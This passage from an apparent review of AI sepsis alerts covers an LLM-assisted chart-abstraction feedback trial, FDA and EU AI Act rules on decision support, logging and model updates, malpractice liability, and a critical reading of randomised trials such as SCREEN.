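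Crossing such a limit should lead to an investigation rather than automatic retraining, since the AUROC may have fallen because the alerts are preventing sepsis. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* suggests checking each prediction as its outcome arrives, which would reveal a change sooner but not explain it. Some figures are easier to interpret, such as a sudden rise in missing lactate results, which points to a data fault whether or not the alerts are preventing sepsis. Ansari and colleagues also show that preventing sepsis in flagged patients does not distort the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis), provided that the model affects treatment only through its alerts. Measuring this value accurately still depends on staff finding the sepsis cases that the model missed.

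### Sending the feedback to doctors instead

A team at UC San Diego used AI to review sepsis records and sent the results to doctors instead of to a prediction model. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster randomised trial of this approach, which assigned patients in groups, by treating doctor. Half of the 66 attending physicians in two emergency departments were assigned to receive feedback promptly, and the other half to the usual process.

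Under the usual process, the hospital reports 20 cases a month on the federal SEP-1 measure, and a doctor hears about a case only if it is in that sample, typically three or four months after the patient goes home. In the other group, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, checked every eligible case at discharge. The researchers ran it three times on each case and took the majority answer. Doctors who had met every requirement got a congratulatory email. The others got a summary of what had gone wrong and how to improve the care or the paperwork, and occasionally a phone call from the head of the sepsis programme.

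Doctors with prompt feedback met the measure in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% in the control group. The estimated improvement was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, but with only 301 patients the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

Much of the improvement may have been in documentation. The largest gain was in the fluid requirement, which doctors failed in 3 of 180 cases with feedback and 16 of 121 without. A doctor can meet that requirement by giving the full volume or by recording a good reason for giving less. Slightly more patients in the feedback group got the full volume, but the difference was not statistically significant.

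The groups were also uneven, with 30 doctors in the feedback group and 23 in the control group after some had left and others had treated no eligible patients. One physician who rated Boussina and colleagues' trial for the evidence service KT+ pointed out that the doctors knew which group they were in, which could have influenced which patients they selected. The concern is reasonable because eligibility depended partly on the diagnosis the doctor had entered.

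In the trial, human corrections were used to improve only the software that reviewed cases after discharge. Three experts checked every eligible case, agreed with the software 92% of the time, and used their findings to improve it. Such learning is much safer here than in a sepsis alert because the software's output could not alter that patient's treatment. The experts were also applying a written rule to a finished record, whereas a doctor answering an alert has to judge an illness that is still developing.

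Feedback to doctors can still affect a prediction model indirectly. If doctors start to record more reasons for withholding fluid, or enter sepsis diagnoses more carefully, the notes and codes will change even if the patients have not. A hospital that later trains a model on those records should check whether any apparent change in sepsis began the same week as the feedback emails.

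## Legal requirements for human review, records and model updates

Anyone retraining a sepsis model first needs to know whether the software is legally a medical device, because the maker of a device cannot change it freely. In both the United States and the European Union, software can still be a device even if it only gives advice and a clinician decides the treatment.

### The American test for decision support

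The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision-support software out of device law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
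2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition comes closest to having the model propose and the clinician decide, but it requires that the clinician also be able to check the reasons for a recommendation. FDA recommends that the maker list the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and show which of the patient's values are missing or unexpected.

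FDA uses sepsis alerts as an example of software that fails the test. Software is a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Such software fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnosis instead of a set of options, and the fourth because it supports an urgent decision. FDA reasons that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they have no time to consider anything else.

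The example doesn't mention machine learning, so read literally, it covers an old pop-up based on SIRS signs as well as a neural network. FDA's examples also cover general deterioration scores. In one, software that reads hourly pulse and oxygen measurements from the record and alerts staff to a worsening patient is a device, partly because FDA counts such repeated measurements as a pattern.

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, although FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Covington's conclusion is right for sepsis alerts. FDA no longer considers urgency under the third condition, but still does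 under the fourth. FDA also now says that it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but the software must meet the other conditions, and an urgent alert does not.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a slide presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives examples of software that can benefit from the new leniency. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a specific antibiotic can also benefit. Oddly, a program that recommends a drug to a doctor may therefore face less regulation than one that alerts a nurse to check on a patient, although the drug recommendation would presumably lose the leniency too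 if it were for a patient in septic shock.

FDA's reading is open to challenge, since the fourth condition in the statute does not mention time. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an insurer's article, reports that Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the previous guidance, from 2022, departed unacceptably from the Act. FDA's guidance is not binding, and a court could disagree with it.

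The argument from urgency is also weaker for patients who might have sepsis but are not in shock. The treatment guideline gives their doctors up to three hours to investigate, and checking the half-dozen measurements behind an alert takes a few minutes. But busy TREWS users rarely explored the explanations they had, so FDA may be right that an independent review often won't happen, even if it is wrong that there is no time for one.

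### ImmunoScore, TREWS and Epic's model

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, was the first sepsis prediction software that the FDA authorised. It uses up to 22 items from the patient's record, including blood markers of sepsis, to place the patient in one of four risk categories. MedTech Dive reports that it also ranks the items by how much each raised the patient's risk.

In its order of 2 April, FDA (2024) limited the ImmunoScore to patients with suspected sepsis and an order for a blood culture. Although the software is meant to assist a doctor who is already considering sepsis, it is still a device, and its label must tell users not to rely on it alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis.

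The order also created a new device category for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. Makers of later products in this category can apply for 510(k) clearance by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. They must test whether users interpret the output correctly, because FDA lists over-reliance among the risks. They must also monitor the software's performance in real use, and tell users how it is currently performing and when it may perform poorly.

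FDA cleared TREWS through this route on 30 April 2026 under the name Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* identifies the two as the same system. Unlike the ImmunoScore, it monitors all adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The summary published with the clearance letter from FDA (2026) describes a test on 7,732 stays, including 233 with sepsis, at four hospitals. A computer first ruled out the stays with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction. Doctors then judged the rest, along with a sample of those the computer had ruled out.

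| Measure | Result | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Septic stays flagged within 24 hours of onset | 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2–84.6) | Lower limit above 80% |
| Other stays never flagged | 89.5% (88.8–90.2) | Lower limit above 80% |
| Flags that were correct | 11.7% (10.0–13.2) | None stated |

The FDA cleared the device on "the totality of device performance", even though it missed its first goal. That decision was defensible, because the ImmunoScore was used for the easier task of sorting patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. But a cleared device can still raise many false alerts. Of the 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, so staff would have had to check eight or nine flags to find each correct one.

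The company says its device is the first cleared one to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, but the published figures do not show whether this is true. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, so some correct flags may have come after sepsis began. The model's 115 inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, which can be signs that a doctor is already worried.

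Epic's model has no publicly known FDA clearance. Bayesian Health's claim to be first suggests that Epic's model had not been cleared earlier, since it also scores patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. Yet Epic's model does what FDA's example describes. Wong and colleagues report that 95 health care organisations were using its second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. In the first years after the 2022 guidance, no hospital publicly reported switching off its sepsis alerts to comply, and FDA took no public action against a hospital for using an uncleared model. Both may have held back because switching off the alerts would have had its own risks for patients.

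### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

European device law is stricter about decision support. *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective* explains that the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 brought such software within the definition of a device. An independent assessor called a notified body has to approve software in risk class II or above. A trained sepsis model would almost certainly need this approval, which would also make it a "high-risk" system under the EU AI Act. A SIRS alert with entirely hand-written rules may be a device without counting as AI.

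The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" package, proposed in November 2025, delays them to 2 August 2028. Software that ranks emergency patients for triage is on a separate list, for which the package delays the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

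Four articles matter most for alerts and overrides:

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Maker | The system automatically records events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Maker | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 19 | Maker | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
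| 26 | Hospital | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

"Authority" could be the most important word here. Melissa Beebe described a hospital in Sacramento that makes nurses follow a sepsis protocol unless a doctor calls it off. Such a hospital could not easily name those nurses as its overseers. It would have to name a doctor and make sure the nurses could reach one. Hospitals must also tell staff and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work.

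Article 12 requires logging, but it lists specific fields only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. A sepsis system could probably comply by recording its scores, alerts and faults, without recording doctors' reasons for dismissing alerts. The log proposed earlier goes well beyond this.

### The American transparency rule

American law imposes no general duty to log overrides of sepsis alerts. Federal privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but these records mostly show who opened or changed what, and when.

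A 2024 rule from the federal health IT office, known as HTI-1, applies to companies that want federal certification for their record software, as most large vendors do. From January 2025, these companies had to let users see 31 facts about any predictive model they supply, including its purpose, training data, measured performance and update schedule. They also had to let users give feedback on decision support and let the hospital export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the location.

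That export is close to an override log, but the rule requires it only for decision support based on published evidence, such as guideline reminders, and not for predictive models. A vendor could therefore comply without providing an exportable record of the sepsis scores that clinicians rejected.

In December 2025, the same office proposed dropping the disclosure requirements for predictive models as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5. The proposal changes nothing until a final rule takes effect, but a hospital would be wise to require the information it needs in its contract with the vendor.

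### Changing a model after approval

Since December 2022, American law has let FDA approve some changes to a device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and how they could affect benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A plan could cover retraining the ImmunoScore on new records, but not extending it to patients without a blood culture order.

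TREWS has no such plan, according to the database entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). If Bayesian Health wants to retrain the model on logged overrides, it must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it needs a new clearance; otherwise it must still review, approve and document the change. FDA received the original application on 6 March 2025 and took almost 14 months to clear it. Yearly retraining would be impractical if every clearance took that long, though a change to an existing device may well go faster.

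Raw overrides would probably not be acceptable as training labels. The rules for sepsis software require makers to justify clinically how they decided which patients had sepsis, and to describe that process for both the training and test data. A clinician's dismissal of an alert is a poor justification for recording that a patient did not have sepsis. The rules also require separate data for training and testing.

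A plan for retraining on a hospital's own records might contain the following. The entries are an illustration, not an FDA template.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Refit the model once a year, with the same inputs, output and intended patients |
| Labels | Doctors review a random sample of stays, including some without alerts; dispositions only help to choose extra cases |
| Test | Stays from later months, with results for each hospital and for emergency and ward patients |
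| Condition for release | At least the same sensitivity as the old version, with no more alerts |
| Release | One month in silent mode beside the old version, then a notice to users |
| Reversal | The old version stays ready for immediate use |

Local tuning, which Epic's second model allows, makes this harder because one set of test results cannot apply to every hospital's version. The FDA allows a plan to cover versions adapted to individual sites, but somebody would still have to test each version. A small hospital may not have enough sepsis cases to test its version well.

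The AI Act takes a similar approach. Changes to a learning system that its maker sets out at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. A hospital that makes a substantial modification takes on the maker's duties, which could happen if its data team retrains a purchased model. The Act also requires makers of systems that keep learning in use to address feedback loops like those described in the previous section.

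### Liability when a clinician follows or overrides an alert

State law mostly governs malpractice in the United States. A patient generally has to show that the clinician did not act as a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this caused the harm. There is little case law on sepsis prediction alerts, so most of what follows applies these general rules to them.

Following an alert does not fully protect a clinician from liability. The labels of both authorised products carry a warning not to rely on the software alone, so a doctor who gave three litres of fluid to a patient with heart failure could not rely on the alert alone as a defence. The warning is sensible medical advice, but it also helps the manufacturer argue that the decision was the doctor's.

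Overriding an alert is not negligent in itself. When seven out of eight flagged patients don't have sepsis, a careful doctor will dismiss most alerts. A patient's lawyer would have to show that the doctor dismissed the alert carelessly, for instance without examining the patient, and that earlier treatment would probably have changed the outcome. The second point is easier to argue for a patient in shock than for one with a mild infection.

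If the surgical resident in the invented log entry were sued, the best evidence for the defense would probably be the recorded reason and the time set for a second examination. The same fields would count against a doctor who closed the alert after two seconds, wrote "CCCC" as the reason and did not return to the patient.

The hospital may face more legal risk than the clinician. For example, the hospital would be responsible for a delay in delivering the alert, not the resident. If monthly reports show that half the alerts on a ward reach people who aren't treating the patient, and managers do nothing, a lawyer can argue that the hospital knew its system was failing. Some hospitals may therefore be tempted to log less. That would also deprive careful clinicians of their defence, and the audit trail would still show who opened the chart and when.

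Hospitals should store later reviews of an override separately from the original entries. Federal law keeps certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but it does not protect the patient's record. Doctors who review a colleague's override will be more candid if their comments have that protection.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to cover lawsuits, which patients often have two or three years to file. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may have no evidence of why a doctor dismissed an alert.

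A new European Product Liability Directive also makes it easier to sue the maker. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The maker of a sepsis model might then have to produce its record of what scores the model gave, which inputs were missing and which version was running.

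## Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The FDA cleared TREWS after a test of its accuracy, but such a test cannot show whether patients do better when staff see the alerts. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose staff see the alerts with similar patients whose staff do not, and the fairest way to form the two groups is at random.

A randomised trial of a sepsis alert tests the clinical response as well as the software. For an alert to save a life, the model has to identify the right patient, the message has to reach someone who can act on it, that person has to act, and the treatment has to work better when given earlier. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, therefore treat the model and the workflow around it as a single intervention. If a trial finds no benefit,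 that result doesn't show which step failed. A mediocre model with an excellent response team could still produce a benefit, so a positive result doesn't prove that the model was good.

The result also depends on whether "usual care" in the comparison group means no alert or an older alert that already flags many of the same patients.

### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN is by far the largest of these trials, with 60,055 patients on the wards of five Saudi hospitals. Its alert used the three-sign qSOFA rule rather than a trained model, so the trial provides evidence about alerting staff to sepsis but can't show whether machine learning helps.

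The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards get the alert in random order until all have it. All 45 wards ran the alert silently for the first two months. After that, five more wards switched to visible alerts every two months until all had switched. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the researchers lengthened two periods to three months because ward admissions fell by more than half at the peak of the pandemic.

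In SCREEN, wards received much more than the qSOFA alert. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes training before each ward switched to the alert, regular webinars for ward leaders, and response targets of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 minutes for doctors. A hospital that installed only the alert would not be copying the intervention tested in SCREEN.

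These are the main results, as reported by Critical Care Reviews. The adjusted ratios are relative risks for death and the use of blood-pressure drugs, and odds ratios for the other outcomes. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with screening.

| Outcome | Screening | No screening | Adjusted ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital by day 90 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
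| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant organisms | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| Code blue (emergency call, usually for cardiac arrest) | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

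### Equal death rates and a 15% reduction

In the first row, the crude death rate was very slightly higher on screening wards (937 of 29,442 patients) than on the other wards (961 of 30,613), but the adjusted analysis found a 15% lower risk of death with screening.

Both can be true because most of the unscreened patients came early in the trial and most of the screened ones came later, during the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of the screened patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the unscreened, and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 15.8%.

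An invented example with 10,000 patients in each group shows how this works:

| | Early patients | Early deaths | Late patients | Late deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 8,000 | 240 (3.0%) | 2,000 | 80 (4.0%) | 320 (3.2%) |
| Screening | 2,000 | 51 (2.55%) | 8,000 | 272 (3.4%) | 323 (3.2%) |

Screening lowers the death rate by 15% in both periods, but the totals for screened and unscreened patients are almost equal because most of the screened patients arrived when more people were dying.

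The crude rates are therefore a poor guide to the effect of screening, but the adjusted figure is only as reliable as the estimate of how the death rate would have changed without screening. In the example, if the late death rate without screening had really been 3.4%, screening would have made no difference to the late patients. SCREEN provided little data on the death rate without screening towards the end, when few wards were still unscreened, and none in the last period, when every ward had visible alerts.

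The planned statistical model may also not have removed all of the time trend. It included the hospital and whether the ward was a COVID-19 ward as fixed effects, but treated the trial period as a random effect. This assumes that changes over time are unrelated to whether a ward has the alert, but in a stepped-wedge trial more wards have the alert in later periods. Analyses of such trials more usually estimate a separate fixed effect for each period. Any remaining trend could have biased the result in either direction, since the pandemic brought sicker patients but doctors also got better at treating COVID-19.

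### The dispute over the size of the effect

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that the trial should not change what hospitals do. The article calls the benefit minuscule and criticises the published paper for not discussing the difference between statistical and clinical significance. It mistakenly calculates from the crude death rates that a hospital would have to screen 1,000 patients to prevent one death. The crude death rate was higher with screening, so these figures imply that screening prevented no deaths.

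The trial's adjusted analysis estimates that one death was prevented for every 206 patients screened (95% confidence interval 140 to 425). If that is right, a hospital with 20,000 ward admissions a year would prevent about 97 deaths annually, which is not a small benefit for a pop-up alert and some training. A stronger objection than the size of the effect is that the benefit appears only after adjustment.

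Sensible Medicine also makes the fair criticism that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. The median stay was slightly shorter with screening (3.7 days against 3.9), so the trial could have missed slightly more deaths in that group, but the difference is too small to explain a 15% reduction.

The size of the reported benefit is also hard to explain. One death prevented per 206 patients is about 143 deaths among all the screened patients, 4,299 of whom triggered an alert. Arabi and colleagues report that in the year or so before the trial, 8.16% of patients who met the alert's criteria died in hospital. At that rate, about 350 of the 4,299 would have died, so the alert would have had to prevent two in five of those deaths. Deaths were probably more common during the pandemic, which would lower that share, but the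 effect would still be remarkably large for an alert.

Treatment changed much less. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.4% of patients on screening wards got intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% on the other wards, and 14.2% had a lactate test, compared with 10.3%. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary of the trial, reports no significant increase in antibiotic orders in that time, probably because many patients were already on antibiotics.

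The same summary reports that deaths fell both in patients with a documented infection and in those without one. The researchers think the alert also helped patients with other conditions, perhaps by prompting nurses and doctors to discuss anyone who was getting worse. This is plausible, since low blood pressure and fast breathing are dangerous whatever the cause, but a fall in both groups would also be expected if the analysis had failed to adjust for a change over time.

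The trial may also have underestimated the benefit, because some patients in the control group were exposed to the intervention. Staff acknowledged more than 70% of the visible alerts, but also about 12% of those that were supposed to be hidden, probably in part because patients moved between wards. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate, which seems about right.

### Harms in SCREEN

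Based on the adjusted ratios, screening 10,000 ward patients would prevent about 49 deaths. It would also lead to about 69 more patients starting kidney replacement therapy, 15 more having a code blue call and 14 more catching *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics.

The increase in kidney treatment is the most worrying, because it is the largest and the least likely to be due to chance. Some patients whom the alert saved may have lived long enough to need dialysis, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because even if all 49 survivors had needed it, 20 more cases would remain unexplained. COVID-19 also damages kidneys, and the screened group had more of it. If the analysis did not fully correct for the pandemic, its estimates of the harms could be biased, as could its finding of fewer deaths.

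According to the trial's summary, code blue calls may have increased without a rise in cardiac arrests. Staff who have just had training on deteriorating patients may call for help sooner.

The *C. difficile* result is easier to believe because an earlier study, cited by Arabi and colleagues, found that infections and antibiotic use both rose after a hospital introduced a sepsis alert. In SCREEN, however, the average number of days without antibiotics was almost the same in both groups (83.8 and 83.9 out of 90). If antibiotics caused the extra infections, the choice of drug may have mattered more than the amount. Newly detected multidrug-resistant organisms became slightly less common, which is hard to explain by overtreatment alone.

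### Trials in intensive care

Trials of trained models have been far smaller. Shimabukuro and colleagues published an early trial of 142 patients in two American intensive care units in 2017. When the model detected sepsis, the charge nurse got a phone call and started the standard evaluation. The control group had only the hospital's existing rule-based detector. Kosmidis and colleagues report that patients in the model group averaged 10.3 days in hospital, compared with 13.0 in the control group, and that their death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower.

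If the groups were about equal in size, that difference in deaths was roughly nine patients. A sepsis alert is unlikely to save one patient in eight, so the true effect was probably much smaller, if there was one. Das, whose company made the alert at Cape Regional, was a co-author.

Two larger trials of rule-based tools in intensive care found no such benefit. Arabi and colleagues describe one with 442 patients, in which an alert based on modified SIRS signs did not change the time to new antibiotics, the amount of fluid given, the length of stay or the number of deaths. In the other, with 417 patients, an electronic tool for evaluating and treating sepsis did not help staff complete the recommended treatment sooner. Alerts may be less useful in intensive care because nurses there already watch each patient closely.

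### Trials in emergency departments

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) studied 598 adults with sepsis in the emergency department at MetroHealth, one of the four health systems in the evaluation of Epic's second model. For 285 patients, the doctor saw a flag that did not interrupt other work and a pharmacist got an automatic message. The other 313 received standard care. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) rate the trial at low risk of bias and report a median time to antibiotics of 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it.

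Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. Case Western Reserve University's announcement, *Early warning system sepsis shown improve survival rates and cut hospital stays*, overstates the result. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that neither hospital deaths (p = 0.086) nor length of stay (p = 0.124) differed significantly when analysed separately.

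The model was part of the hospital's record software, probably Epic's first sepsis model, which MetroHealth used before the second. If so, the model that did badly in Michigan's 2021 test helped patients get antibiotics 42 minutes sooner. The pharmacist may account for much of this improvement, since a pharmacist who knows that a patient may have sepsis can have the drugs ready and remind the doctor. The trial can't separate the pharmacist's effect from the flag's because the same patients got both.

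In Thailand, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) randomised shifts in the emergency department of one large hospital. During some shifts, a trained model's alerts appeared on a screen that all staff could see. Taj and colleagues say the other shifts used a conventional rule-based alert, but another review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, describes the comparison as standard care.

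| | Model's alert (256 patients) | Comparison (318 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within one hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Median time to antibiotics | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |

Both percentages differed significantly (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02), but the gain was small. A simple test that treats all 574 patients as independent gives the same p-values, so the analysis may not have accounted for patients on one shift sharing the same doctors and crowding. If it did not, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Taj and colleagues also have some concerns about bias, because the groups were unequal and everybody knew which shifts had the alert.

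Scott and colleagues tested a trained model in four children's emergency departments in Colorado and found no benefit. Their trial, *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), was another stepped wedge, with five ten-week periods. The model predicted septic shock in children who did not yet have it. Of 1,331 visits by children with suspected sepsis, 979 took place with the alert visible and 352 with it silent.

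The main measure was whether a child got both antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of the first suspicion of sepsis. This happened in 39.0% of visits with the alert and 38.9% of visits without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.88, so the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Children were about equally likely to go into shock in both groups.

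The trial's design made a benefit hard to find. According to BiotechHunter's registry entry, *Implementation Trial of Predictive Modeling to Enhance Diagnosis and Improve Treatment*, the trial identified patients when staff suspected sepsis and began an evaluation. Timing for the main measure also started at that suspicion. If the alert made a doctor suspect sepsis an hour earlier, timing would start an hour earlier too, and the main measure would show no gain.

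The researchers suggest another explanation in the University of Colorado School of Medicine's *3 Qs for QI* (2025). These hospitals had been working on sepsis care for ten years, and an alert may help more in places without that history. The other emergency department trials fit this idea. An alert saved 42 minutes at MetroHealth, where the control group waited three hours, and four minutes in Thailand, where the control group waited 50 minutes. But three trials with different models, patients and measures are too few to establish a pattern.

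The Colorado clinicians liked the alert and still had it six months after the trial. They saw it as an unobtrusive safety net against a rare disaster. They may be right, but a trial of this size could not detect the benefit of an alert that prevents one missed case every few years.

### Pooled results and newer trials

In *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025) combined the seven randomised studies they found on sepsis alerts of any type for adults, with 3,409 septic patients in total. The pooled odds ratio for death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18), so the alerts might reduce the odds of death by as much as 40% or increase them by as much as 18%. Patients with alerts got antibiotics about five minutes sooner and left hospital about a quarter of a day earlier, but neither difference was statistically significant.

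The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low and urged guideline panels to reconsider their advice to screen for sepsis, but the 2026 guideline kept its strong recommendation. The review did not prove a benefit or rule one out, and much of the uncertainty comes from having only 3,409 patients. SCREEN's planners calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in the death rate from 3.13% to 2.46%, although a trial in septic patients needs fewer because more of them die.

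The search for this review ended in June 2024, six months before SCREEN was published. The review's odds ratio of 0.84 is close to SCREEN's relative risk of 0.85, which is mildly reassuring. Adding SCREEN would narrow the confidence interval considerably, but the combined result would then depend mostly on SCREEN's correction for time. Reviews that also include non-randomised studies tend to be more favourable to alerts. One example is *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, in which only 6 of the 36 studies were randomised.

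Randomised evidence on trained models has grown slowly. Taj and colleagues searched for studies to the end of May 2026 and found only the MetroHealth and Thai trials for adults with sepsis outside intensive care. Kosmidis and colleagues, who searched until June for research relevant to nursing, list no sepsis trial newer than the one in Colorado.

The two SEPTIC trials test an older and very common kind of sepsis alert, a pop-up that interrupts staff. American hospitals commonly base these pop-ups on SIRS signs. Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* is the registry entry for the emergency department trial, and the other trial covers patients already admitted to hospital. Hospitals have used such pop-ups for years without good evidence that they improve care, so even a negative result would be useful in giving them a reason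 to switch the pop-ups off.

### Recipients, answers and overrides

The trials differ in almost everything that determines how a decision is shared between software and staff:

| Trial | Alert | Comparison | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | qSOFA rule | Same alert, hidden | Bedside nurse, doctor and charge nurse |
| Shimabukuro | Trained model | Existing rule-based detector | Charge nurse, by phone |
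| Tarabichi | Trained model | Standard care | Emergency doctor and pharmacist |
| Thai trial | Trained model | Rule-based alert or standard care | All emergency staff, on a shared screen |
| Scott | Trained model | Same alert, silent | Emergency doctors and nurse practitioners |

SCREEN is the only trial that clearly required a response to the alert. At MetroHealth, a doctor could keep working without responding to the flag. When an alert appears on a shared screen in a busy department, everyone may assume someone else has dealt with it, although the Thai staff evidently noticed it often enough to treat some patients sooner.

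Taj and colleagues conclude that an alert's benefit seems to depend as much on who receives it and what they do as on the model's accuracy. The MetroHealth and Thai results give this some support, since the Thai model had an AUROC of 0.93 but saved far less time than MetroHealth's. But the Thai hospital was already fast, so the comparison is weak evidence at most.

Overrides get little attention in accounts of these trials. According to the summary of SCREEN's results, physicians "assessed sepsis in one-third of cases", which probably means they judged about a third of the alerted patients to have sepsis. If so, most of the other alerts were either overridden or unanswered, but the summary does not separate the two or report what happened to the patients. Taj and colleagues list who received each alert but not how often anyone rejected one.

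### Testing the clinician's review

None of these trials isolates the effect of the clinician's review, because clinicians decided on treatment in both groups. The groups differed only in the information or prompting clinicians received. If patients did better with an alert, the trial can't show whether the clinician's freedom to refuse it helped by preventing unnecessary treatment or hurt by allowing real cases to be missed.

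Researchers can isolate the effect of one part of the arrangement by varying only that part. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* did this for the message in an intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Florida in 2015. The detection software stayed the same, and the way each alert reached the clinician was randomised. The Thai trial may have come close to isolating the effect of the model, if the comparison shifts did have a rule-based alert that reached staff in the same way.

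A hospital could test the clinician's review by randomly assigning its wards to three groups. In the first, the alert would stay hidden. In the second, a clinician would see the alert and decide whether to order a lactate test and blood cultures. In the third, a nurse would do those tests after every alert without waiting for approval. Comparing wards with hidden and visible alerts would measure the effect of alerting staff. Comparing the second and third groups would show how many needless tests the review prevents, how much delay it adds and how many patients with sepsis miss the tests because of it.

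Such a trial should be ethically acceptable if doctors still decide on antibiotics and fluids, since a needless blood test does little harm and some hospitals already make nurses follow a protocol for every flagged patient. It would have to be large, because the patients who matter most, those with sepsis whose alert a clinician would have dismissed, are uncommon. At Johns Hopkins, only about 7% of alerts appeared to be cases of this kind.

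## Outcome studies without randomisation

Most of the evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from studies that did not assign anyone at random. Some of these studies examine whether patients do better once a hospital turns its alerts on. Others examine whether, where alerts are already on, patients do better when a clinician confirms the alert promptly. People often confuse the two kinds of result, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a sepsis model needs the first.

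### Prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts

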